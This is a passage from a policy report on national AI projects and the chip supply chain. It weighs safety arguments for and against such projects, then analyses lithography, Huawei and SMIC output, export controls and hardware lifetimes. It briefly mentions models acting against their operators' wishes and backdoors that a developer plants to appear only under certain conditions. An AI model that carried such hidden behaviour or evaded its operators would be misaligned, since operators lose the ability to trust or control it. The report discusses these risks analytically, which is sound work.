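"Less safe" can mean more capable of serious harm or less reliable. A very capable model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, or could act against its operators' wishes in ways they can't stop. An unreliable model does harm by getting things wrong, for example when a chatbot tells a widow she has no right to a pension, or a hospital system leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary.

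A weak model is less dangerous in an attacker's hands but may well do more harm through mistakes in ordinary use. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), about two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A competent attacker would have little use for one of these smaller models when better ones are free to download. But suppose a benefits office answers a million questions a year, and a foreign model would get 2% of them wrong and the national model 5%. Choosing the national model would then mean 30,000 more wrong answers each year.

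These errors matter more in government than in most businesses. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out in *Why Sovereign AI Demands More Than Just Data Centers and Chips* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that citizens often can't opt out of state services. Someone who dislikes the tax office's chatbot can't go elsewhere, as a shop's customer could.

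### The case that national projects reduce safety

The pessimistic case has four premises:

1. Every additional developer is another place where someone can build a dangerous model, steal it or release it.
2. Late entrants have smaller safety teams and are under pressure to catch up, so they take more risks.
3. National prestige discourages people from reporting bad news about a project.
4. The state is developer, customer and regulator at once, so nobody with power over the project has a clear interest in stopping it.

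If all four premises hold, national projects add risky developers and make their mistakes harder to catch. But any one could fail while the others hold. For instance, a conflict of interest could hide the faults of even a weak welfare chatbot, while an extra developer adds to the risk of catastrophe only if its models are capable.

In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes one of the broadest versions of this case. He expects countries seeking fully domestic stacks to start an arms race. He predicts that governments will then use national security to justify secrecy and channel development through a few institutions with security clearances, and that military uses will crowd out medicine and education. CNAS's index shows little sign of a military takeover so far. In the first half of 2026, 80% of new projects were for infrastructure such as data centres,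 and the industry-specific ones included shipbuilding and finance as well as defence. However, the index would probably miss secret programmes.

Others focus on the number of developers at the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone, themselves included, from advancing towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow "very high-risk AI" only inside an international joint laboratory. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says that safety advocates have largely hesitated to support European frontier models because doing so might add another party to the race. He thinks this is a bad reason, and that their hesitation loses them influence with their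 own governments.

The arithmetic behind the worry is simple. If each of $n$ capable developers has an independent chance $q$ of a disastrous accident, theft or release in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 1%, the total is about 3% for three developers and 9.6% for ten. But $n$ includes only developers whose models could do serious damage, and few national projects qualify. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the combined computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States.

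This is only reassuring for now. If the computing power needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, a country that stays three years behind the frontier will eventually have a model as capable as today's best. By then an attacker might be able to download something similar, in which case the national project would add little risk.

### Do late entrants cut corners?

Support for the premise about late entrants is mostly theoretical. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several models of AI races, including a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. In another, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. That result is close to the pessimists' claim, but it may not apply to national projects, because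 they often add new public money instead of dividing a fixed pool.

Smaller states are mostly missing from this work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players and lists "smaller sovereign states" among its omissions. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, diagram how one country's AI power could provoke a rival to build more, but they have not yet simulated this hypothesis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can change the outcome.

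In the one directly relevant experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a game in which two companies race for a prize. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, each company chooses Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moves it forward by 1 and costs money, while Unsafe moves it forward by 1.5 but raises its own risk of a setback later. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins the prize.

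A player who is two steps behind a rival that always chooses Safe can draw level by choosing Unsafe four times in a row. Domingos and Han found that players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, and that players responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round.

This is evidence that being behind makes people take risks, but a national AI project differs from the game. A ministry that wants a decent Thai-language model isn't competing for a single prize, and it can get what it paid for even if its model is well behind OpenAI's. The experiment is more relevant to a government that has promised its voters a world-class model. Also, the risk in the game falls on the company that takes it, whereas a stolen or badly controlled model could hurt people anywhere, so real developers may have even less reason to be careful.

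The leading companies are under pressure too. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic, long seen as the most safety-focused of the big laboratories, narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. The pessimists therefore need to show that late entrants behave worse than the companies they are trying to catch. The experiment can't settle this because its players were not governments or laboratories.

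The claim that prestige leads engineers to hide problems has the least support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Barnhart's work on how prestige drove the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union, but that work explains why states compete, not whether their engineers hide problems. Frazier's account of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 comes closer. Earlier summits had concentrated on safety, but in Paris, French officials spent much of their effort promoting the French developer Mistral, and President Macron courted investors with promises to "simplify" EU rules. This shows that national pride can push safety down the agenda, but not that anyone concealed a failure.

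### When the state builds, buys and regulates

Private developers have a conflict of interest because they profit from the models whose safety they judge. A regulator is supposed to correct for this, but it may not want to find faults in a model that its own government paid for, promised to voters and uses to run public services.

The problem is clearest where the state owns the companies. *Sovereign AI, but Who Watches the State?* (2026), an opinion article by Raditio Ghifiardi in Modern Diplomacy, focuses on Indonesia. The country's state holding company, Danantara, manages assets worth nearly $1 trillion, or roughly 71% of GDP, and is directing money into data centres, minerals for chips and AI models. According to Ghifiardi, it also performs functions that once belonged to government policymakers. A citizen who complained about a leak of her data might be appealing to a body that collects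 dividends from the company responsible.

The Gulf states have similar arrangements. HUMAIN, a Saudi company chaired by the crown prince, belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund and runs everything from data centres to Arabic language models. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) analyses the Chinese state as investor, procurer and regulator of AI.

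A government can have a conflict of interest without owning shares in AI companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) covers the country's AI Safety Institute in one chapter and the promotion of its AI industry in the next. The government also supports five groups of companies building Korean models.

In 2025 The Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law* reported that one official was writing the detailed rules for the AI Basic Act, while the European Union was assigning 140 people to its own AI legislation. That September, the same newspaper's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* described a draft that called for "minimum necessary regulation" and a period of guidance before any fines. These facts are consistent with the idea that promotion crowds out oversight, but also with a government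 that prefers light regulation, as do many governments that aren't building their own models.

Critics have described the conflict of interest well but haven't measured its effect on safety. Ghifiardi's main historical examples are the state oil companies of Venezuela and Mexico, PDVSA and Pemex, which suffered from political meddling. They are examples of bad management rather than lenient safety enforcement. A proper test would compare how one regulator treated state-backed and private developers after similar failures.

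Governments can reduce the conflict by keeping their roles as owner, policymaker and regulator apart, as the OECD and the World Bank have long advised. Brazil, for example, routes its AI money through a development bank and leaves data protection to a separate authority. India has mostly given grants and subsidised computing power instead of buying shares, but Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes reports that it may take a small stake in Sarvam, one of the country's leading AI companies.

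Kalash recommends that a separate public fund, rather than the ministry that regulates or uses AI, hold any such stake. The fund would have limited or no voting rights, independent regulators would enforce the same safety rules on everyone, and ministries would buy AI through open tenders. These measures address pressure that comes from ownership better than pressure that comes from prestige, since a prime minister can pressure a regulator even if the state owns no shares.

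### The case that national projects increase safety

The optimistic case also has four premises:

1. Foreign developers test less in local languages than in English, and they answer to foreign law.
2. A state that holds a model's weights can inspect it, test it and switch it off.
3. Building models gives a government people who understand how they fail, which makes its regulators more competent.
4. Several independent systems avoid a single point of failure and keep any one company or country from gaining too much power.

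The point about language has some support from both sides. Frazier, who opposes fully sovereign AI, accepts that AI systems perform much worse in Arabic, Thai and Punjabi than in English. Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025), in *Sovereign Large Language Models*, report that national models in Brazil and Albania do better than global ones on local benchmarks. In December 2024, BgGPT, a Bulgarian model, beat some popular models, especially those of its own size, on Bulgarian school exams. However, these exams test knowledge, not safety, so a model could pass them and still give a Bulgarian speaker instructions for making a weapon.

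A model built by a domestic developer doesn't necessarily have a local outlook. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes a model from Taiwan's national academy that gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's National Day. Training data from China probably contributed to the mistake.

A government that holds a model's weights can keep a tested version in service for as long as it likes, while a foreign supplier may change or withdraw a model without asking. The strategic director of a Swedish hospital group that was testing the national model GPT-SW3 told Bondarenko's sources that he valued having complete control over it. But even experts who inspect a model may miss a backdoor, which is behaviour that a developer could plant to appear only under certain conditions. *Against Comparative Advantage*, by a former member of the UK government's Foundation Model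 Taskforce, notes that finding backdoors is still an unsolved problem. That risk favours training a model from scratch over adopting a foreign one, provided the state can keep attackers away from its own training data.

A state has less power to switch off a model once it has released the model openly, as many states do. Chavez lists seven countries' projects, and all seven had released their models openly or intended to. Open release spreads the national language and attracts developers, but the state can then switch off only its own copy. This hardly matters for a small language model, but for a very capable one it would remove most of the safety benefit of state control.

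State control can also be harmful in itself. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* warns that authoritarian governments can build censorship into national models and use AI investment to improve surveillance. It cites an experiment in which the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek had more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini did, but suppressed it more aggressively. A benchmark that tested only local knowledge would therefore have made DeepSeek look like the best choice for Chinese workers.

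Chavez applies the argument about expertise mainly to diplomacy, saying that a country with its own model has shown technical skill and has a better claim to a seat in international talks on AI. Engineers who have trained a model plausibly make better regulators too, but regulators can also learn in other ways. The British taskforce decided that a national "BritGPT" was a poor use of public money, and it later became the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tests other developers' models. There is also little comparative research. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds a gap in the literature on the rules that middle powers have adopted for general-purpose AI.

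This argument is also in tension with the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, which is to keep regulators strictly separate from builders. Regulators learn most from builders when the two work closely together.

Having several national models protects against a shared failure only if the models are independent. If two unrelated models each have a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, the chance that both have one is 0.25%, but it could be close to 5% if both are adapted from the same base model. CNAS found that most national model projects with a disclosed base model adapt a foreign open-weight one, most often Meta's Llama, so many could share the same faults.

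### The problem of capable models

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* discusses the argument about power most fully. It compares a single Western project to build human-level AI with several competing ones. A single project would reduce racing between Western developers, and it might be easier to secure against theft, though this is uncertain. But whoever controlled it would hold a great deal of power. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would be worse, mainly for that reason. *AI centralization and the One Ring* shares the concern about power but concedes that scattered development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

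This reasoning is hard to apply to most national projects. A model with 7 billion parameters doesn't limit the power of OpenAI or the Chinese government. To do that, a country would need a model close to the frontier, which would be worth stealing and dangerous to lose control of. The benefit of spreading power therefore tends to come with the risk of spreading dangerous capability, and a weak national model brings little of either.

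Abecassis and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, propose that middle powers pool their computing power, data and researchers in a joint laboratory. They dismiss separate national champions as fragmented and behind the frontier. Several governments would share control of the laboratory, which would not have to maximise profit. They expect its commitment to responsible development to attract researchers unhappy with secretive companies. Other developers might then have to improve their own practices to compete for staff, in what Abecassis and colleagues call a "race-to-the-top".

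This proposal answers some of the pessimists' concerns. Because several governments would be in charge, no single one could easily hide a failure in order to protect its prestige. But the laboratory would be a new developer at or near the frontier, which is what some safety advocates fear. Abecassis and colleagues also urge governments to act quickly because latecomers risk lasting weakness, and the same kind of pressure led players in the experiment to choose Unsafe. Under the proposal, the founding members would decide whether to release the models openly, and if they did, they would give up control over who used them.

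A joint laboratory that replaced national projects would be safer on this count than one that ran alongside them, but it would be much harder to negotiate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI with the failed plans to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War, and expects some of the same obstacles. It also points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligent AI. Even governments that insist on separate projects therefore have a selfish reason to share warnings about dangerous AI behaviour and methods for preventing it.

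## Chips and the machines that make them

Every national AI project runs on accelerators, and no country makes leading accelerators entirely at home. The United States designs the best ones but gets most of them from factories in Taiwan. China uses imported machines to make its own accelerators, which are weaker and far fewer. The European Union has the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines but no leading accelerator.

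### From design to data centre

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia write code that describes what an accelerator should do. Design software turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it for errors. In 2025 the US government stopped the main suppliers of this software from serving Chinese customers for about five weeks. The order covered two American firms and Siemens, a German company, because Siemens runs its chip software business from the United States.

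TSMC then builds the layout on a silicon disc called a wafer, one thin layer at a time. Lithography machines print each layer's pattern, and other machines deposit material, etch it away and measure the result. TSMC cuts the finished wafer into pieces called dies. A die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, because a lithography machine can't print a bigger area at once.

The die does the calculations but can't store much data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory beside it. Thousands of tiny wires link the two through a thin slab of silicon underneath them, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Assembling these parts is called advanced packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, for example, joins two large dies to eight stacks of memory. One bad connection can ruin the whole package, including the expensive memory.

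Server makers, most of them Taiwanese, mount the accelerators in racks. Each of the 72 accelerators in a Blackwell rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only about 100 gigabytes a second to another rack. The links between racks use optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light. The largest maker of these modules, Innolight, is Chinese, so American data centres depend on China for a part that is rarely mentioned in debates about chips.

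The accelerator and memory figures below are Epoch's estimates for 2026. The share for immersion machines, an older type of lithography machine, comes from *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* in Tom's Hardware. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Home country | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany | Three firms dominate |
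| Accelerator design | Nvidia | United States | 23 million H100 equivalents, against 0.88 million from Huawei |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Only supplier |
| Immersion lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 98.7% of the market |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | China's Naura ranks fifth among all toolmakers |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Makes Nvidia's main accelerators |
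| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nvidia alone takes 52% of world output |

Some of the materials also come mostly from one or two countries. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, which goes into power chips and the lasers in optical modules. Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive chemicals for EUV lithography. Chipmakers also need helium to cool wafers, and most of it comes from the United States and Qatar.

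In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. In October 2025 it announced that foreign firms would need a licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value, with case-by-case review for advanced chips. It suspended both measures that November as part of a trade truce, but repealed neither.

Mineral controls can do serious damage, but they are easier to prepare for than the loss of a machine. The world produces only hundreds of tonnes of gallium a year, so a government can store several years' supply fairly cheaply, and the refining methods are not secret. Chipmakers coped with a neon disruption in 2022, when Russia's invasion shut the main plants in Ukraine, which had purified about half of the neon used in their lasers. Chip production continued because firms had stocks, recycled their gas and found other suppliers.

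### How EUV lithography works

A lithography machine shines light onto a patterned plate, the mask, and shrinks the image onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line it can print in a dense pattern is roughly

$$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and $k_1$ depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

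The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They are known as immersion machines because they put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises $NA$ to 1.35. Their limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an $NA$ of only 0.33 the limit falls to about 10 nanometres. (Names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" are labels for generations of manufacturing process and no longer match the size of anything on the chip.)

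EUV light is hard to make and use. In ASML's machines, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines keep its whole path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Two German firms supply the most difficult parts, with Zeiss making the mirrors and Trumpf the laser. Even Zeiss's mirrors each reflect only about 70% of the light, so about 3% ($0.7^{10}$) is left after ten reflections.

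A company copying ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needs an extremely bright light source and nearly perfect mirrors, and has to keep both working around the clock. ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in large-scale production until about 2019. A Chinese rival could go faster by studying ASML's patents and hiring its former staff, but it would still have to replace hundreds of specialist suppliers, many of which would not be allowed to sell to China.

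China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Asia Times, citing a Reuters investigation, describes a machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen that produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. The Chinese government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

Tom's Hardware reports that one Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Other things being equal, a machine with that source would expose wafers at about a sixth of the speed. Tom's Hardware also reports that another group's source converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. These are respectable laboratory results, but they don't measure progress on the mirrors, which could be the harder problem.

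Even countries that are allowed to buy EUV machines have to wait for them. ASML (2026) put its capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to increase it by 30% for 2027, to about 85. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reports that planned supply will still not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. A government that decided today to build a leading-edge factory would compete with TSMC, Samsung and Intel for machines.

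### What older machines can do

A chipmaker without EUV can print a dense pattern in several passes. It splits the pattern into sparser ones that a DUV machine can handle, prints one, and then prints the next in the gaps. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its most advanced chips this way.

Repeated patterning takes longer and leaves more room for error. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour, but if a layer needs four passes, the machine completes that layer on about 82 wafers an hour. The passes also have to line up to within a few nanometres. Suppose a chip has 20 difficult layers, each needing three passes instead of one, and each extra pass succeeds 99.5% of the time. The 40 extra passes alone would cut the yield, the share of dies that work, to $0.995^{40}$, or 82%.

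Large dies make the problem worse, and accelerators have some of the largest. If defects fall randomly across a wafer with density $D$, the yield of a die with area $A$ is about

$$Y = e^{-DA}.$$

Epoch applies this reasoning to Huawei's chips. If 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre smartphone dies worked, the same defect density would leave 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies mainly to raise the yield. The 70% is an assumption, and manufacturers can still use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, so the real yields could be quite different.

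SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend accelerator takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a recent Huawei phone chip that found continued progress on density but a significant gap in efficiency, and less efficient chips raise a data centre's electricity bill for the same work.

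A country without EUV can use repeated patterning to make useful accelerators, but it will make fewer of them, at a higher cost, and they will be about two generations behind. Epoch expects SMIC's process to stay at the 5 nm level or worse until at least the end of the decade.

### The United States

American and Chinese companies take part in most or all of the 14 layers that Liu and Turobov map, while most European countries are strong in only a few. But the United States still depends on foreign suppliers for several steps, and taking part in many layers can't make up for a missing step.

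The most serious gap is fabrication. TSMC's plant in Arizona produced the first American-made Blackwell wafer in October 2025, but at the time the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Rubin needs a newer process, which TSMC didn't plan to introduce in Arizona until 2027. The American plants have therefore reduced dependence on Taiwan more for older accelerators than for the newest ones. Intel, the main American-owned alternative, has advanced factories in Arizona and Oregon, but Epoch expects TSMC to make Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, too.

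Memory is another weak point. Among the main suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Micron has its headquarters in the United States but makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. Supply is so tight that Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 gigabytes of memory for its Rubin Ultra accelerator, down from the terabyte initially reported. A small national computing centre is unlikely to have an easier time getting memory than Nvidia, the world's biggest buyer.

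The factories in Arizona and Oregon also depend on ASML's lithography machines and Japanese chemicals, so the United States fails the self-sufficiency test. Building more factories in the country would not be enough to change that.

The cut-off test is harder to judge. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are US allies, and each needs American technology. ASML, for instance, builds its EUV light sources in San Diego. A coordinated refusal to supply the United States would damage the countries that took part, so it is very unlikely.

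But a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would have much the same effect, whether or not anyone was willing to trade. The United States would keep the world's largest stock of accelerators, but for several years it could replace only a fraction of them. Most of its rivals would also lose TSMC as a supplier, so its lead could survive even as its progress slowed. China is the exception, because it already has to manage without TSMC.

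### China

China has domestic firms at nearly every step, but they are far behind the leaders at the steps that matter most for AI. Huawei's most powerful accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for chip performance, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

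A large part of that output depends on foreign memory:

| Accelerator | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the units combine a Huawei design with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024, and Epoch assumes the last of Huawei's stockpiles will run out in 2026. The split between sources is uncertain, especially the smuggled share, which Epoch infers partly from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

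If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Under an optimistic forecast of Chinese memory production, Huawei's output could reach 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These comparisons are based on arithmetic performance. If we instead compare how fast the chips can move data, which often matters more for inference, Huawei's output using only Chinese memory would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028.

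The latest news is better for Huawei but doesn't remove the memory problem. Huawei has brought its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, took in 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year earlier. Some of that came from higher prices during a worldwide shortage, and only about 9% of CXMT's wafer capacity goes to high-bandwidth memory, but the money can pay for new factories.

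SMIC's capacity probably does not limit Huawei for now. In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend production would need at most 20,000. Cambricon and other Chinese accelerator designers compete for the same wafers, as do phone makers. SMIC's business is increasingly domestic. Chinese customers brought in 90.8% of its record $3.19 billion revenue in the third quarter (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

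Chinese chip factories still buy most of their equipment from foreign suppliers, although domestic suppliers' share of purchases rose from about 10% in 2022 to 35% in 2025. Domestic suppliers provided more than 40% of the etching and deposition machines but only 18% of the lithography machines, and those were mostly for older chips and packaging. China still makes all of its advanced chips with ASML machines already installed there.

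A state-owned company in Shanghai has reportedly begun making immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML plans to expand its capacity to about 170 in 2027. The Financial Times compared an earlier machine from one of the Shanghai company's engineering teams to an ASML model from 2008. Many critical parts for the Shanghai company's machines come from Japan, so a Japanese export ban could stop production. The machines are also unproven at producing chips reliably in volume.

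Huawei hopes to compensate for its weakness in lithography by stacking dies. It plans to use this technique in its Ascend accelerators in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack denser dies. The machines that bond the layers are largely free of export controls, but the leading suppliers are Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, compared with about 27% in the first half of the year. China is therefore working around a European chokepoint in lithography by becoming dependent on European bonding machines, at least until Chinese ones catch up.

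It is hard to establish which leading models Chinese developers have trained on Chinese chips, because they often don't disclose their hardware, and a model that "runs on" Ascend chips may have been trained on other chips. In the best-documented case, Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend accelerators. This shows that large training runs on Ascend are possible, but customers may find them harder because they don't know the chips as well as Huawei does.

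Companies other than Huawei have found it harder to train models on its Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch blames Huawei's immature software, which could improve as more laboratories use it. Many training clusters in China already use Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

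Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia's chips, and some evidently can get them. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers had probably diverted computers with Nvidia chips, according to the Associated Press's *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026). Senators pressed him on smuggling into China and on Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore.

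China fails the self-sufficiency test on lithography alone. It does better on the cut-off test than any country except perhaps the United States, because it could go on making some accelerators. These would be few and years behind the frontier, and production would last only as long as the foreign machines in its factories kept working.

### Why ASML does not give Europe the chain

ASML gives the European Union a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, which neither the United States nor China can replace soon. Europe is also strong in optics, lasers and bonding machines. But the factories that use this equipment to make leading accelerators are in Taiwan. Europe has no comparable chipmaker of its own and no large producer of high-bandwidth memory, and the advanced plant in Ireland belongs to Intel, an American company. If foreign suppliers stopped selling accelerators to Europe,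 it could not make its own replacements.

ASML could still help Europe bargain. The Dutch government could threaten to block exports of the company's machines to a country that withheld chips. Because ASML has more orders than it can fill, it could sell those machines to other customers and lose little money. But the obvious targets would be Taiwan and the United States. Europe gets its accelerators from TSMC, and ASML gets its light sources from California, so carrying out the threat would soon hurt Europe too.

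The US government also influences what ASML sells. The *MATCH Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would press allied governments to stop their companies from supplying certain chipmaking machines to China and from servicing machines in listed factories. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would extend its own rules to foreign-made equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. Lawmakers have since softened parts of the bill, but as of late November it was still a draft with its main proposals in place.

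The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump. If the Netherlands fully controlled its chokepoint, it would not need to lobby another country about how to use it. Control is also uneven within the EU, since the Netherlands issues ASML's export licences and the other member states can only try to persuade it.

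### How long installed hardware lasts

A country that loses its suppliers keeps its data centres. How long they stay useful depends on how fast the hardware fails, whether the operators can maintain the software, and what the country wants to use the data centres for.

Meta published one of the few detailed records of failures. Over 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the accelerators and their memory interrupted the run 220 times. That is about 9 faults a year for every 100 accelerators. Operators could fix many of these faults with a restart or a repair, so 9% a year is probably a high estimate of permanent losses, at least while the hardware is fairly new. If a fraction $f$ fails permanently each year, the share still working after $t$ years is $(1-f)^t$.

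The last column below compares the cluster with a rival cluster whose computing power doubles every year, which is roughly how fast Epoch expects Nvidia's output to grow from 2026 to 2028. Both clusters start at 100%.

| Years after the cut-off | Still working at 5% loss a year | Still working at 9% loss a year | Size relative to the rival's, at 9% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 91% | 46% |
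| 3 | 86% | 75% | 9% |
| 5 | 77% | 62% | 2% |

On these assumptions, a cluster that runs existing models for public services could plausibly remain useful for five years or more, though its capacity would slowly shrink. A cluster meant for frontier training would stop being competitive after about two years because it would be too small by then, even though it would still work. If a war in Taiwan cut off everyone's chip supply at once, rivals would grow more slowly and the two-year estimate would be too pessimistic.

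A good accelerator can stay valuable for years when nothing better is available. The H100 came out in 2022, but a Chinese laboratory that managed to get some still has little reason to replace them with Huawei's newest chips.

Software that no longer gets updates keeps working, but its security flaws go unfixed and new models may not run on it. Skilled operators can fix some of these problems themselves, because much of the software for running models is open source. Epoch cites a test on one type of Nvidia rack in which one such program produced 9,228 tokens (pieces of words) per second per accelerator and another produced 1,920. A gain that large would offset many years of hardware failures. The lowest-level software, such as Nvidia's drivers and the code inside the chips, is much harder for outsiders to maintain.

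Governments can also buy spares in advance. To have 10,000 accelerators working after five years, a country would need to start with about 13,000 if it lost 5% each year, or 16,000 if it lost 9%. It would also need spare power supplies, pumps and optical modules, which are cheaper and come from more suppliers. Such a reserve would protect public services quite well, but it would not keep a country near the frontier, since the spares would become outdated along with the chips in use.

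Chip factories are more fragile than data centres. A data centre that loses a tenth of its accelerators can still do about nine-tenths of its work, but every wafer in a chip factory has to pass through lithography, so a few broken lithography machines can hold up a whole production line. These machines also need constant attention. Servicing and upgrades for installed machines made up about 30% of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026.

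The MATCH Act's limits on servicing could hurt China sooner than a ban on new machines. Servicing includes repairs, software updates and training. Chinese factories have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market to keep older ASML machines going. Nobody outside the industry knows how long these workarounds would work for the machines that print China's best chips. If they worked for only a year or two, a full cut-off could end China's production of advanced accelerators while most of the accelerators it had already installed were still running.

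## Cloud services and foreign jurisdiction

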